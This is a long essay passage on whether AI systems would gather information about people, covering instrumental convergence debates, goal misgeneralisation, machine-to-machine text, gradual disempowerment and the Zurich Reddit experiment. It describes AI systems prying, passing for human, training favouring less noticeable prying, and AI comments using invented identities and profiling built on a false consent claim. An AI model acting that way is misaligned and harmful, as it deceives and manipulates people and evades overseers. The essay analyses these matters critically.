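Following the answer raises the program's expected payoff from 6 to 8, so the question is worth asking if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 2. If the answer were right only 60% of the time, the question would be worth nothing. Even when the answer indicated type Y, message A would do as well as message B, so the program could always send message A without losing anything.

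When a program questions a person, the main drawback may be the person's reaction. Suppose some officials, equally common in both types, dislike being questioned and will refuse the next message, whatever it says. If a quarter of officials react this way, the program's expected payoff falls from 8 to 6, and it gains nothing by asking. If only one in twenty does, the expected payoff falls to 7.6.

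A machine can lose less by asking questions if it passes for human. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of officials would refuse after a question from an obvious machine, but only one in twenty after the same question from an apparent colleague. Being taken for human would then make a pointless question worth 1.6. The effect might be reversed on subjects that people would rather raise with a program, such as the Army's SGT Star, than with a person. The example applies as long as people react better to a human for some of the questions a program might ask.

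### When asking does not pay

Good's theorem assumes that information takes no resources to acquire or store. Bostrom points out that it often takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, and that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. An agent may even do better by giving up some of its ability to learn. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

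The theorem also assumes that observing something does not change anything the outcome depends on. That is reasonable for reading a thermometer, but a person may react to being asked a question. An official who is asked "Do you worry more about cost or safety?" may realise that the program is choosing its pitch, and distrust both messages. Asking would then have changed how the official responds to the messages, which is what the program was trying to learn.

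Such cases are one reason to doubt that learning is always worthwhile. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The philosopher Wheeler describes the usual defence, that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden drawback to learning. Once we count that drawback, the problem becomes an ordinary trade-off, like the one with the officials who refuse after being questioned. The defence probably saves the theorem in most cases involving people, but it makes the theorem less useful for predicting how a machine would treat them, because questioning people usually has some drawback.

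Bostrom adds that the standard model assumes other agents cannot inspect what the learning agent knows. If officials could check what a program knew about them, they might trust one that had chosen to know nothing, so the program might win more approvals by staying ignorant. The situation is very different for a machine that passes for human, because the people talking to it do not know what it is and so are unlikely to know what it has learned about them.

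The theorem also assumes a reasoner that always maximises expected payoff and updates its beliefs correctly, which real machines may not do. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would come close to this. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up its resources for no benefit. Others could also make money from its inconsistency. A system able to redesign itself would therefore have a reason to remove such flaws, even before anyone exploited them. Bostrom doubted that this reason applied so generally. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, has little to lose from some inconsistent beliefs.

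*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, published by the philosopher Paul Graves in 1989, extended the theorem to reasoners who are not certain of what they have observed. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not generally extend to reasoners whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, such as someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. An AI system could easily be less orderly than either kind of reasoner. The theorem is best read as a reason why seeking information would usually help a capable system, though such a system might still fail to seek it.

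### The premises behind a machine's own agenda

To conclude that a machine will gather information about people for itself, we need four separate premises:

- The system pursues a goal across situations, so that something it learns now can help it later.
- Facts about people help it reach the goal.
- Asking costs the system less than the answers are worth to it.
- No person gave it the goal.

A machine with a lasting goal will gather information if facts would help it reach that goal and asking questions takes little effort. A sales program that a company had told to win customers would also meet these conditions. In the worked example, the program's calculation is the same whether its operator chose the goal of winning approval or the goal arose by accident in training. The agenda belongs to the machine only if no person gave it the goal, and Good's theorem does not address where the goal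 came from, because it takes the payoffs as given.

Omohundro's chess robot does not meet this condition, because somebody gave it the goal of winning at chess. If it broke into a rival's computer to study the rival's opening moves, it would be serving a purpose that a person had specified badly, since its owner wanted it to win and did not think to forbid break-ins. This robot might be as dangerous as one with an unassigned goal, but the problem would be different. The owner could in principle fix it by describing better what she wanted, provided the robot allowed the change.

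If an employer tells a conversational program to fill a vacancy, the program might ask applicants about their children because parents of young children turn down night shifts. The employer never requested the question and may not know about it, but the answers serve the employer's goal. Unrequested questions are therefore weak evidence that a program has a goal nobody assigned it.

The premise about a lasting goal also excludes some systems. A chatbot that answers each message separately, keeps no record and takes no other action has no later use for what it learns. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks that language models on their own do little to pursue goals in the world. But he notes that people already build them into larger systems in which a user states a goal, the model plans how to reach it, and the system carries out the plan and adjusts to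 the results.

Bostrom argues that a rational agent would usually try to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require this. The case for information-gathering does not depend on Bostrom's claim, since the machine only has to keep its goal until the information becomes useful.

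### Gallow's objections

The strongest criticism of the convergence thesis concerns the premises about usefulness and cost. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what she wants for its own sake. He represents a set of desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world might be, and treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all such functions. He then asks which choices her desires are likely to favour in a given decision.

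Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would be valuable for Sia to have with the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue them. Gallow could do more with a billion dollars, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. To predict what Sia will do, we need to know the drawbacks and her alternatives as well as the benefits.

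People sometimes reply that a superintelligence would see little downside to doing anything. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so an assumption about the downsides Sia sees is an assumption about her desires, and anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of making one. If Sia's only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible, she has no reason to improve her mind first, because that would delay the milk.

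Good's theorem shows that free information is never a disadvantage, and Gallow says the same of any free ability. Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent machine, would be no worse off with free birthday candles or a free ability to dance the Macarena, but we do not predict that superintelligent machines will spend their time acquiring candles. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the theorem to predict behaviour.

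Gallow also proves that, whenever the expected consequences of two acts differ, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that information is free, because Sia might dislike asking questions, and then asking would not be free for her. As Gallow points out, the result also does not refute the convergence thesis, which is about what is likely.

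When he turns to probabilities, he finds that Sia is somewhat more likely than chance to make choices that leave less to luck, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards resources, survival or cognitive enhancement. Bostrom discusses information under cognitive enhancement.

Gallow does not test questions like the one in the worked example, but two of his biases seem relevant to them. Without the question, the program has two plans, sending message A or sending message B. With it, the program has four, because it can also follow the answer or do the opposite. In reply to comments on a draft, Gallow explained that an agent with random desires is somewhat biased towards early acts that open up more plans, because there are more of them, and against plans that leave more to chance. He was discussing plans to gain power, and had no idea which bias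 would be stronger. If the comparison holds, random desires alone may give us little reason to expect Sia to ask.

### What the replies save

Tarsney gives the most developed reply to Gallow. He thinks there is some truth in the convergence thesis and tries to state it precisely. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a finite set of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are random, to represent ignorance of what they are. No outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, and every possible assignment of values has some chance. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about from there.

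This shows why free information is useful whatever the goal. A program that can ask a free question can still choose any lottery it could choose before, since it can ignore the answer, and it can usually choose some new ones as well. Having those extra choices doesn't leave it worse off under any goal.

The comparison is harder when asking can close off other options. If the program spends a day on the question, it gains some lotteries but may lose others, such as getting its approval today. Whether it should ask then depends on its goals. Tarsney argues that power is a convergent instrumental goal and counts information as one way of gaining it, but he also proves, more generally, that in many situations we cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about its final goals. His results are more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power,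 which a program that chats with job applicants is far from having.

Others doubt the formal case for power-seeking for different reasons. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that earlier proofs do not support the conclusions people draw from them. Tarsney agrees that the proofs are limited. Most of them assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and one assumes a world divided into regions with particular rules for how resources grow. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* claims that arguments for instrumental convergence depend on an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that their supporters have not given one.

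*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the view more modestly. It notes that even Gallow finds biases towards preserving desires and keeping choices open, but concedes that nobody has settled how large those biases are.

Gallow's criticism is strongest when we know nothing about a machine's goals or situation. We usually know more about a machine that passes for human. It spends its time talking to people, and its success often depends on what they do next, so facts about people are likely to help with most goals it could plausibly have. Asking one more question may also take it very little effort. This argument does not assume random desires or superintelligence. But it supports only the premises that information is useful and easy to gather, which hold equally for a machine doing exactly what its operator told it to do.

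### How training might produce an unassigned goal

Developers do not write a list of goals into a language model. They reward some of its outputs and adjust it so that similar outputs become more likely. Researchers describe two ways in which this could give a system a goal that nobody intended:

- In reward misspecification, the developers reward a poor proxy objective, such as how long customers keep talking when they actually want satisfied customers.
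- In goal misgeneralisation, they reward the right thing, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards during training.

Suppose developers train a program to settle complaints, and the versions that learn about a customer's job and family settle more of them. Training will then reward personal questions, and the program may go on asking them after the company has moved it to answering queries about opening hours. This alone would be only a bad habit, but it would look more like a goal if the program found new ways to get the same details when customers ignored its questions, or searched the company's files for them.

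Punishing such behaviour might not remove it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that seeking power often leads to useful results, which earn rewards, so developers who penalise it when they notice it may end up rewarding less noticeable forms. Prying could work the same way. If reviewers mark down blunt questions but approve of friendly conversations that draw out the same facts, training will favour friendly prying. That would be a trained tendency rather than an unassigned goal, unless it came to guide the system's behaviour in new situations.

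Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, which leaves open how likely training is to produce each one. He also allows that designers might succeed in giving a machine the goal they chose, in which case the best prediction is that it will pursue that goal. Gallow raises two doubts, though he sets them aside for the sake of argument. He asks why an intelligent machine would need desires at all, given that most technology works without them. He also suggests that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could have wanted.

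Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove reliably. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built from language models are easier to align with what people want than agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the claim that reward misspecification or goal misgeneralisation would have the feared effect in language models, and argues that the case for power-seeking may need specific assumptions about how a system is built.

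The doubts are weaker for a system that developers first train to imitate text and then train with rewards for finishing long tasks. A user may still state the system's objective in plain words, but the rewards could have strengthened habits that helped with many earlier objectives, and gathering information is a likely example. Gallow's suggestion that training gives a machine the goal of its task is less reassuring here, because developers have trained the system on thousands of different tasks.

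## The view that words written for people increasingly pass between machines

An exchange could also stop serving human purposes without any machine having goals of its own. Suppose a tenant's boiler breaks and she asks an assistant program to complain. The program turns her one line into a polite letter. Her landlord's software sends a sympathetic reply and closes the complaint, because the landlord rates the software by how many complaints it closes. The tenant's program files the reply as an answer. Nobody has read either message and the boiler is still broken, though no person or machine was trying to cause this.

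On this view, software will increasingly write, read and answer text on everyone's behalf, as it does with the tenant's letter. The letter is invented, and the evidence that such exchanges are becoming normal is mixed.

### Books scanned for an AI

In October 2005 George Dyson, a historian of technology, gave a talk at Google, which was then scanning library books in bulk. According to *Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson, 2005), one of his hosts told him afterwards that the books were not for people: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI."

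This remark came from one unnamed person, and Google also scanned books for people to use. Its scans let readers search for books, gave copies to people who could not read print, and served as backups in case a library lost the original. In a follow-up essay, *The Universal Library*, Dyson (2005) described a fear that scanning would strip books of their souls, but pointed out that a scanned text can always be printed on paper again.

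The host's remark better describes what Anthropic did almost twenty years later. Three authors sued the company for copying their books, and the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". His team bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw the paper away.

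Anthropic then copied selected books for training, and software removed their headers and page numbers. The judge held that copyright law allowed the training and the scanning of purchased books, but not the library of pirated ones.

The authors had written for people, and the discarded copies would never reach any. But the ruling leaves little doubt that the scanning served Anthropic's purposes. Anthropic valued well-written books because its customers wanted Claude to write well, and it kept books it had decided not to train on in case it found another use for them. A novelist who had hoped to move a reader had instead supplied a company with a sample of good prose. The case fits the view that machines gather information for their operators at least as well as it fits the view that words written for people increasingly pass between machines.

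### Writers who address the machine

Some writers therefore treat AI models as part of their audience. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) recommends this to anyone who has ever posted on social media. He says he uses language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects many others to do the same, so changing a model's answers even slightly would influence a lot of people. He also guesses that models may favour writers who treat them as important, much as scholars tend to cite those who cite them. His last reason is a kind of immortality, since a model that had absorbed his work could tell his great-grandchildren what he thought.

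Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, goes further. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he describes writing as a way to influence future models and to leave traces of oneself that later minds could recover. Dan Kagan-Kans, in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, quotes him as saying that much of the value of writing now is "simply to get stuff into LLMs". Branwen reasons that today's models will help produce the data that trains later ones, so a text they learn from now could affect everything that follows. He thinks it will be too late to have much influence once models mostly teach themselves. He also thinks that a far more capable AI might one day recreate individual people from what they wrote.

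Kagan-Kans suspects that people will happily hand most of their reading to machines, and that some novelists will have to choose between writing for a machine and writing for nobody. He reports that public-relations specialists already advise clients to state their intentions and use plenty of headings so that chatbots pick up their text. Cowen thinks writers addressing AI can leave out background because the models already have it. Experiments on how machine readers choose are a better guide than such advice. If writers do follow the advice, people who still read for themselves may find the writing duller or harder to understand.

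Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was mostly unpersuaded. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, a 2025 response to Kagan-Kans, he considers three reasons for writing for AI:

- **Teaching models what you know.** ChatGPT sometimes refers Alexander to his own posts, and he would be glad if it sent other people there too. He expects this to be useful for only a few years, until models can review the evidence as well as he can.
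- **Persuading them.** Alexander imagines writing a good argument for atheism. AI companies will probably train their models to be neutral about religion whatever the texts say. If they don't, a model that averages everything written on the subject will hardly notice one essay, and a model that thinks for itself may be able to think well beyond it.
- **Helping them recreate you.** Alexander has no practical objection, but he hates models' imitations of his style and finds the idea creepy.

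His argument about persuasion is convincing for religion, which people have written about for millennia. It is weaker for obscure subjects, where a model may have few texts to learn from and its developers have no reason to override them. Someone who writes the only careful account of a rare plant disease could well determine what a chatbot says about it.

That writer would still be trying to reach people, such as a farmer who asks the chatbot why her crop is dying. Cowen's main reason and the only one that Alexander finds appealing in practice also depend on human readers. Only the hope of impressing a future machine, or of surviving inside one, requires no human reader, and few people write for that reason.

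### What the traffic figures count

The "dead internet theory", which has circulated on forums since the 2010s, holds that most activity online is not human. Its supporters gained a statistic in June 2026, when Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots had overtaken people. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the bots' share at 57.5% of webpage requests. The French technology company Thales dates the crossover to 2023. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports Thales's latest estimate, that automated traffic made up 53% of the total in 2025.

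Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for HTML, the files that make up ordinary web pages, according to PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026). VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that this excludes video streaming, mobile apps, games and email. The bots' share also varies by time and place. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) put it at about 56%, down from a high of 62% within the previous week, and at more than 90% for requests from Gibraltar.

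Nine months earlier, FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* (2025) had relayed a Cloudflare figure of around 30%. Bot traffic has grown since then, but the earlier figure was for web traffic in general, so part of the jump may come from counting something different. Some bots also go uncounted. Detection systems recognise bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern, but Osmonbekov notes that browsers run by AI agents often imitate people well enough to escape detection.

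A more basic problem is that the number of requests doesn't measure attention. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen says that one question to a research agent can set off about twenty searches. *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*, a news article reposted by the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026), estimates that a person might visit five websites before buying something, while an AI service might visit 5,000.

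Under these estimates, bots could make up 57.5% of traffic whether people have delegated a good deal of their errands or almost none. Suppose that an errand takes a person five page requests, and that all bot traffic comes from delegated errands. Bots will then reach 57.5% when people have delegated about a quarter of their errands, if each delegated errand takes 20 requests, or just one errand in 740, if each takes 5,000. In practice, though, much bot traffic has nothing to do with errands, as search engines have sent bots around the web for decades.

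HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI-driven bot traffic into three types by purpose. The company sells protection against bots, and its data cover only its own customers.

| Type of AI traffic | What it does | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | Collect text in bulk to build models | 67.5% |
| Scrapers | Fetch current information, often to answer a question someone has just asked | 31.9% |
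| Agents | Click, fill in forms and sometimes buy things | The remainder, under 1% |

Traffic from agents made up only 1.7% of AI traffic by December. It had grown by 7,851% in a year, a figure that news reports often repeat, but it started from almost nothing. About 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages, and 2.3% was at the checkout.

Nearly all of this traffic serves an identifiable human purpose. Training crawlers collect data for AI companies, and HUMAN Security attributes about 96% of AI traffic to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, though it warns that some bots falsely claim to belong to well-known companies. Scrapers mostly gather information for whoever asked a question, and agents usually shop on someone's behalf.

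People have not abandoned the web either. Among HUMAN Security's customers, human traffic grew by 3.1% in 2025, against 23.5% for automated traffic. But *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, reports that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in under a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. Cloudflare has an interest in this finding because it sells tools for blocking crawlers or charging them for access. Still, a fall of that size would be better evidence for the view than the 57.5% figure, because it would mean that writers were losing human readers as well as gaining automated ones.

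None of these figures measures what happened to the tenant's letter. They leave out email, and a page request doesn't show whether a person wrote the page or whether anyone read the answer a machine took from it. We don't have a good estimate of how much writing passes from one machine to another without a person at either end.

### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest argument that human purposes could drop out is about institutions, not web pages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to take it from them. The argument has five steps:

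1. These systems serve people tolerably well at present. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, informed and cooperative.
2. As AI becomes able to do more of this work at lower cost, competition pushes institutions to use it. A company that keeps people in a job that software does better may lose out to one that doesn't.
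3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond to them, and votes and purchases lose some of their force.
4. Institutions already have incentives that partly conflict with what people want. AI may pursue those incentives more effectively than human staff did.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies pay for political campaigns and for much of culture, and culture affects how people vote, so a loss of influence in one area makes it harder to recover influence in another. Eventually the loss could become irreversible.

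Culture is the part of this view closest to the tenant's letter. Until recently, a story or an idea could survive only if people remembered it, repeated it or paid someone to copy it. That didn't guarantee that good ideas would spread, but ideas nobody cared for usually died out. If software writes, selects and reads most texts, a text can spread because it suits the software. People might still see some of the results, but their taste would no longer decide what survived.

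A similar argument applies to governments, which rely on workers for taxes, soldiers for defence and officials to carry out decisions. Any of these groups can refuse. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to administer and enforce its laws would depend much less on its citizens' consent. Political scientists have long made a related argument about governments funded by oil revenue.

An institution can respond to people's preferences only if it finds out what they are. A shop learns what customers like from what they buy. If customers' software agents do the buying, the shop's records will show which descriptions and prices the agents respond to, and the shop will adjust its pages to suit the agents. It may then learn less about its customers even though it collects more data.

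There are already small signs of this. Osmonbekov reports that Seer Interactive, a marketing firm, has been warning clients since 2023 that agentic browsers can inflate engagement metrics and distort visit lengths. In effect, the programs pass for human in the website's statistics. An editor who dropped a series because of such figures might be responding to the behavior of software while believing that readers had lost interest.

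Misleading web statistics are a long way from the permanent loss of human influence. Osmonbekov cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that AI agents handle only about 1% of the work people could plausibly give them. The argument is a forecast about what happens when that share is much larger, and we can't check it against present experience.

One objection is that such impersonal systems are nothing new. The statistician Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell liken language models more to library catalogues than to individual minds. *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi's post about an essay they wrote together, places the models in an older family of "monsters" that simplify and repurpose human thought, including the market. In his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, Farrell adds bureaucracy and democracy, and observes that each can look like an all-devouring monster from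 below, even though modern societies could not do without them.

The comparison is a useful corrective, since an institution can already answer people without anybody having listened, as when a tax office sends a form letter. But it does not fully answer the argument, because markets and bureaucracies have always needed people to run them. A clerk can see that a rule is absurd and quietly make an exception, and if enough clerks refuse to apply the rule, it fails. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing this check.

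People may also not need to be useful to be well treated. Many states look after children and pensioners, who do little paid work. This is only partly reassuring, because these groups are protected largely by relatives, voters and taxpayers whose cooperation the state still needs. The disagreement is about whether laws and customs that people established while they were indispensable would continue to protect them afterwards. There is very little evidence either way, so it seems reasonable to take the argument seriously without treating its conclusion as likely.

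### Whether software counts as a reader

The view also assumes that something important is missing when only software has read a text. Lawyers have argued about a version of this assumption for more than twenty years, because if a machine's reading doesn't count, it may not invade anyone's privacy.

In December 2005 the judge Richard Posner defended a vast programme of government surveillance in the Washington Post, arguing that machines cannot invade privacy merely by processing data. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy quoted his reasoning that day. There is too much data for people to read, so computers first search it for names, addresses and telephone numbers that may be useful to intelligence agencies. Posner thought this harmless because "a computer is not a sentient being". He added that the search even protected privacy by keeping most of the data away from intelligence officers.

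Posner's argument is most plausible when the search is narrow. Joho the Blog's *Perfect Eavesdropping* discusses a search of hundreds of millions of inboxes that would pick out only messages containing an exact string of words. People whose messages did not match would lose very little, although the blog acknowledges that many of us still have a confused feeling of violation. An American appeals court took a similar position in Warshak v. United States, saying that a computer scanning emails for viruses or pornography does not invade anyone's privacy in the emails' content. *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) quotes and questions this passage. A language model that summarises every message is very different, because its summary could contain anything the message did.

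One reply from critics is that the machine's reading determines whom people investigate. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a hypothetical person who buys fertiliser and a large truck and emails an address in Lebanon. An algorithm flags the combination, and a government agent pulls the person's bank records, purchases, browsing and contacts. The person had been asking an uncle for advice about expanding a farm. The algorithm may have kept the agent from seeing other people's records, as Posner said it would, but it also led the agent to open this person's.

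Machine reading can also have effects when no person sees the text. In *Gmailosaurus*, Calo (2008) accepted that no Google employee was reading his email, but he was concerned that the scanning let Google's advertisers use the content of their competitors' emails to compete with them. If a florist emailed a quotation to a customer, a rival's advertisement might appear beside it, and the florist could lose the sale even if no one at Google had read the email.

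Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) agreed with Posner that computers are not sentient and cannot do anything by themselves, but objected to his conclusion. This point arguably helps Posner's critics, because if a computer does nothing by itself, then some person decided what it should look for and what should happen when it finds it. European data-protection law takes this approach and, according to Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill*, doesn't distinguish between access by machines and by people.

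Google offered a different defence in 2013, when Gmail users sued it for scanning their messages. Scientific American's *Google filing says Gmail users have no expectation of privacy* quotes the company's comparison with a business letter, whose sender can't be surprised if the recipient's assistant opens it. The comparison is odd for anyone who thinks machines don't read, because an assistant is a person and may well read the letter. Techdirt's *How Is Consumer Watchdog 'Helping' When It's Trying To Destroy Services* argued that someone who sends an email allows the recipient to view it however he likes, even in a service that puts advertisements next to it. That may justify the recipient's choice of email service, but it doesn't settle what the service may do with the information it finds.

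Courts have been more willing to treat machines as readers in copyright cases. In the Anthropic case, the plaintiff authors compared training a model to teaching a person to read and write. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the comparison but used it against them, reasoning that nobody should have to pay each time they reread a book, remember it or draw on it in their own writing. Technology companies have therefore benefited from claims that software scanning an email is unlike a human reader and that software training on a book is like one. These claims are not strictly inconsistent, because privacy and copyright law protect different interests, but they rely on different parts of what a reader does.

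A reader can act on a text, and can also understand and care about what it says. The landlord's software acted on the tenant's letter by closing her complaint, so for practical purposes it had read the letter. But as far as anyone knows, nothing in the software understood that she was cold. If Posner was right that a message sifted by a computer is as private as an unopened one, then her letter had reached nobody.

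## Whether it matters that people cannot tell

A machine can read what people write without passing as human, but it is less clear whether it must pass as human to gather information through conversation. If people would tell a program as much as they would tell a person, an operator could collect the same information with a chatbot that disclosed it was a machine. Some well-known critics of AI nonetheless think the main danger is that machines could pass as human.

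### Counterfeit people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made this case in The Atlantic in 2023. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his claim that AI now lets anybody make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real in many online settings, and that these are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted the law to forbid making them. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023) quotes his political argument, which starts from the premise that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Dennett feared that powerful companies and governments would use counterfeit people to control citizens' attention and play on their fears until they accepted their own subjugation.

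The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares fake humans to fake money. Fortune's *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail* (2023) quotes his warning that "trust will collapse" if people can't know who is real. Once forged banknotes are common, shopkeepers begin to refuse genuine ones, so forgery also harms people who never accepted a fake note. In the same way, someone who has confided in a fake person may doubt the next real one.

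In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) called Dennett's essay alarmist and noted that it amplified concerns Harari had already expressed, so we should not count Dennett and Harari as independent sources. Both were predicting what would happen once fake people became far more common than they were in 2023.

Harari argues that we lose twice when we debate politics with a bot that is impersonating a human. We waste our time, because we cannot persuade a propaganda bot. We also reveal more about ourselves the longer we talk, which helps the bot improve its arguments and change our minds. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes an early version of this argument from April 2023, and *Yuval Noah Harari asks* (Tony, 2024) reprints the fuller version from the New York Times.

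Only the first of these losses depends much on the disguise. People who knew they were facing a bot would not try to convert it, because even if it conceded a point, it would start its next conversation from the same instructions. The second loss could happen with a bot that admitted what it was, provided people kept talking to it. A disguise may draw people into the argument and keep them there, but their replies can be useful information without it.

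### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich did something close to what Harari had described. They used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 34 undeclared accounts and analyses 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than 1,700 comments. The researchers' own draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers replies to 1,061 posts. They wrote it while the experiment was still running, which may explain its lower figure.

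The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also received a profile of the person who wrote it. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

To build a profile, another language model read the person's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the instructions. The model had to look for clues such as mentions of college or retirement, regional slang, local sports teams and the political forums a person visited, then pick from fixed options such as progressive, conservative, centrist or unknown. The instructions also falsely stated that the users had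 given informed consent. Zhan and colleagues had used cover stories to stop their chatbots from refusing to pry, and the Zurich researchers may have had the same reason.

The models wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post. A language model then chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The account posted the reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

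Some of the replies included made-up personal histories. 404 Media quotes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and checked samples by hand. They found that 43% of the comments claimed some identity for the writer and about 46% referred to the identity of the people they were addressing.

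The draft gives these success rates:

| Kind of comment | What the model had to work with | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and a profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Not applicable | 3% | 2–3% |

The gap between the machines and the human baseline is large but hard to interpret. Each machine comment was the best of a batch, while the human figure comes from comments of all qualities. The researchers also picked posts that models could answer without knowing recent news. They dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478, fewer than half of those the accounts had replied to. The gap still remained after they allowed for how soon each comment appeared.

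The first two rows are more relevant to Harari's argument. Profiling the poster raised the success rate from 16.8% to 18.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second of his two losses was therefore small here, at least when the bot was working from guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A bot that kept talking might learn something more useful, such as which objection still troubled the person. The Zurich accounts rarely had the opportunity, because they almost never commented twice in the same discussion. The 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 discussions.

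### Why the researchers never published

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. The forum did not allow undisclosed AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers, who apologised for breaking the rule but said that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

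Few people outside the university seem to have been persuaded. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, because it manipulated people deceptively and without consent. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were debating people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's debates, without experimenting on anyone.

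According to 404 Media, the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Search Engine Journal reports that the moderators also alleged that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

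Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university formally warned the principal investigator, though it initially argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data.

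The ethical objections do not depend on whether the disguise worked. The experiment could not measure the effect of concealment, because every account concealed that an AI was writing and there were none that disclosed it for comparison. The researchers also did not need the disguise to gather information. The profiles came from posts that other people on Reddit could read, and the researchers could have compiled them without writing any comments.

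### What people tell a machine they know is a machine

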